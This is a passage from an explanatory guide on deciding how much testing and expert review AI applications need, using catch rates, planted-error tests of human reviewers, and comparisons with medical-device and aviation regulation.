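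A developer can apply both rules in order. The worst plausible harm should set the minimum, which is specialist test cases for any application that could seriously injure someone or cost them a lot of money, and an automated test set for the haiku generator. Expected harm should then determine where to add testing or review beyond that minimum. This takes more work than either rule alone, but it keeps developers from skipping the most important tests because they underestimated the probability of harm.

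### Does expert review reduce the testing needed?

Expert review of the output does not by itself justify less testing. Suppose the developer of the patient-reply drafter decides that at most 25 harmful replies a month may reach patients. The table shows the highest failure rate the drafter can then have before review, and how many tests without a failure would support the claim that its rate is no higher.

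| Catch rate | Highest acceptable failure rate before review | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 1,400 | 4,200 |
| 90% | 1 in 200 | 600 |

The share of tests that review saves equals the share of errors that reviewers catch, so the inference is correct, but the size of the saving is unknown until someone measures that catch rate. Measuring it takes fairly little work. If reviewers miss no more than three of 76 representative planted errors, the developer can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such errors, which would replace 5,400 of the 6,000 tests. The drafter's own error rate would still have to be below 1 in 200 for it to have a good chance of passing all 600 remaining tests.

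Rules in other industries differ on how much a human check should count. The FDA asks manufacturers to judge the risk before counting any protective measures, so a doctor's review can't lower the level of documentation it requires. Under IEC 62304, a user who checks values before anyone acts on them can lower the software's safety class, but the Johner Institute says the manufacturer has to verify that the check works, usually with usability tests. A software component that monitors another part of the same system does not lower the class. Under that rule, a filter built into a chatbot would not count as an independent check.

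The FAA lets designers rely on a pilot's response only after they have verified that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. It does not require a figure for how often crews will succeed, because it considers crew errors infeasible to quantify. That is reasonable for emergencies most pilots never face, but a clinician approves drafts every day, so an employer can measure how often errors get through.

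Until there is a measurement, the developer can at least check whether the decision depends on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI-assisted checks of payments in SNAP, the American food-aid programme. The main model assumed that AI flagged 80% of detectable errors and that people corrected 80% of the real errors it flagged. When either rate fell to 60% with the other still at 80%, checking only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. A weak reviewer can therefore harm the result as much as a weak model, and testing only the model leaves the reviewer's performance unmeasured.

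### Testing the model and its reviewers together

Testing the model and its reviewers separately can also mislead, because reviewers may be worst at catching the errors that matter most. The next table divides the drafter's 250 harmful replies a month into three types, with invented catch rates.

| Type of error | Harmful replies | Severity of each | Catch rate | Replies that get through | Harm that gets through |
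|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading but minor | 200 | 10 | 90% | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong advice about a drug | 40 | 150 | 75% | 10 | 1,500 |
| Failure to recognise an emergency | 10 | 450 | 20% | 8 | 3,600 |
| Total | 250 | 50 (average) | 85% | 38 | 5,300 |

The clinicians catch 85% of the errors but prevent only 58% of the harm. A developer who used 85% in the formula would expect 1,875 units of harm to get through, about a third of the true figure. If a new model eliminated the minor errors, the catch rate would fall to 64% even though the clinicians performed as well as before.

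*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test experts in a different setting. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons in front of them. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

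The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid, and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They noticed 55% of the four-point errors but 29% of the two-point ones. The researchers left out errors that required knowledge from outside the video, and experts might notice an even smaller share of those. In one video, all 12 experts accepted a false statement about when DNA replicates, although the AI had correctly flagged it.

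Where the AI's score was a planted error, the experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing it. Leaving a score unchanged was often reasonable, because each expert already had an independent score and could ignore the AI. But if a clinician notices a mistake in a drafted reply and sends it anyway, the mistake still reaches the patient. A test for the patient-reply drafter should therefore count the faulty replies that clinicians would have sent, not the problems they noticed.

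The choice of planted errors also affects the measured catch rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. A developer who only inserts false statements, and never removes true ones, will therefore probably overestimate the catch rate. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged half of every paper could have scored well.

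A joint test could work as follows:

1. Collect errors that the application made in earlier tests, and group them by type and severity.
2. Put them into otherwise ordinary drafts, including some errors made by deleting a fact.
3. Mix these drafts into the reviewers' normal work, and give reviewers only their usual time and tools. Tell them that such tests happen, but not when.
4. Count the harmful drafts that reviewers approve and the good drafts that they make worse. Stop every planted error before it reaches anyone.
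5. For each type of error, multiply the number the model normally produces by the share that reviewers missed and by the severity, then add up the results and any harm from drafts that reviewers made worse.

If one draft in 200 contained a planted error, the drafter's monthly traffic would include 250 planted errors. That is enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about six percentage points, but 50 clinicians would see only about five each, too few to assess them individually. Airports have the same problem when they test screeners with planted images of weapons. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling a lot of data, using a large and representative set of images, and allowing for how difficult each image is. Clinicians' results should also allow for difficulty, so that someone who happens to get harder errors doesn't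 look careless.

Asking clinicians whether review is going well is no substitute for measuring their performance. Many clinicians in the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed felt that AI drafts reduced their burden, even though the time savings were inconsistent. Their sense of how many errors they catch could be just as unreliable.

### Changes that reopen the decision

The developer should record the numbers used to decide how much testing and review an application needs, and note which changes would make them out of date.

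| Change | Terms it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Probability, and catch rate if its errors look different | The full test set, then the joint test |
| A wider task, such as a summariser that starts drafting clauses | Probability, severity and catch rate | The severity rating, with new cases for the added task |
| A new audience, such as teenagers on a companion chatbot | Uses, probability and severity | Tests with realistic messages from the new users |
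| Removal of review | Catch rate | The whole calculation, with a catch rate of zero |

If clinicians had been catching 90% of the drafter's errors, removing review would raise the expected harm tenfold. A clinic may also remove review gradually, for instance by sending "routine" replies automatically or by doubling the number each clinician must approve per hour. The clinic should therefore run a new joint test whenever clinicians have less time per reply, even if they still sign every one.

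Developers should also revisit the decision when evidence from real use suggests they misjudged the risk. The companion chatbot's developer expects ten harmful outputs a month. If that estimate were right, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing 20 or more in a month, so 20 confirmed cases would be strong evidence that it was too low. Ten confirmed cases would also be worrying if the developer finds only a fraction of the harmful outputs.

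Small changes are too frequent for a developer to hold a long meeting about each one. Under American law, the FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical device, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new approval. The summariser's developer could similarly decide that new wording in the instructions only has to pass the automated tests, while a new type of contract always needs review by lawyers.

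### Who rates the application

The developer usually supplies the numbers. A low result saves it money and time, and it can get one without lying. With a catch rate of 30%, the drafter's expected harm is 8,750 a month. Halving the estimates of uses, probability, severity and the share of errors that reviewers miss would reduce this to a sixteenth, about 550, and each of the four estimates might still sound reasonable by itself.

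Makers of medical software also rate their own products, but the rules limit what they can gain by underestimating the risk. A manufacturer must explain its chosen level to the FDA, which can ask for more information. For some products, such as software that checks whether a blood donor and a recipient are compatible, the FDA recommends the higher level from the start. Under IEC 62304, unclassified software falls into the highest class. This is a much better default than Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score when an answer is unknown.

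The Johner Institute recommends developing all medical software to the standard of the highest safety class, partly because debating the class can take longer than a lower class would save. This is good advice for measures that take little effort, such as automated tests and records of every version, but it would not work for expert review of every output from an application that writes a million haikus a month.

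Zhou recommends that companies separate the people who build an application from those who validate it, and decide in advance which test results block a release. The validators still work for the company, so they need the authority to delay a launch. An outside testing firm is more independent, but it may hesitate to disappoint a developer who could hire someone else next time. A hospital that buys the drafter could choose the testing firm instead of the developer.

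Different parties could also supply different numbers. The developer is best placed to measure the failure rate, and the hospital can measure how many errors its own clinicians catch. The hospital too may want a high catch rate, though, if it has already bought the product. An outside assessor could then repeat a sample of both tests. Litvak published the altered papers, the planted errors and the systems' answers, so anyone can recount the errors they caught. A hospital can't publish its patients' messages, but it could let an assessor inspect some of them under the same confidentiality rules as its staff.

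The developer should have the least control over the severity ratings, because other people bear most of the harm. Patients may not know how a language model works, but they can explain how a missed emergency or a leaked diagnosis would harm them. A patient group or a regulator could review the ratings before testing begins, when the developer has no good results to defend.
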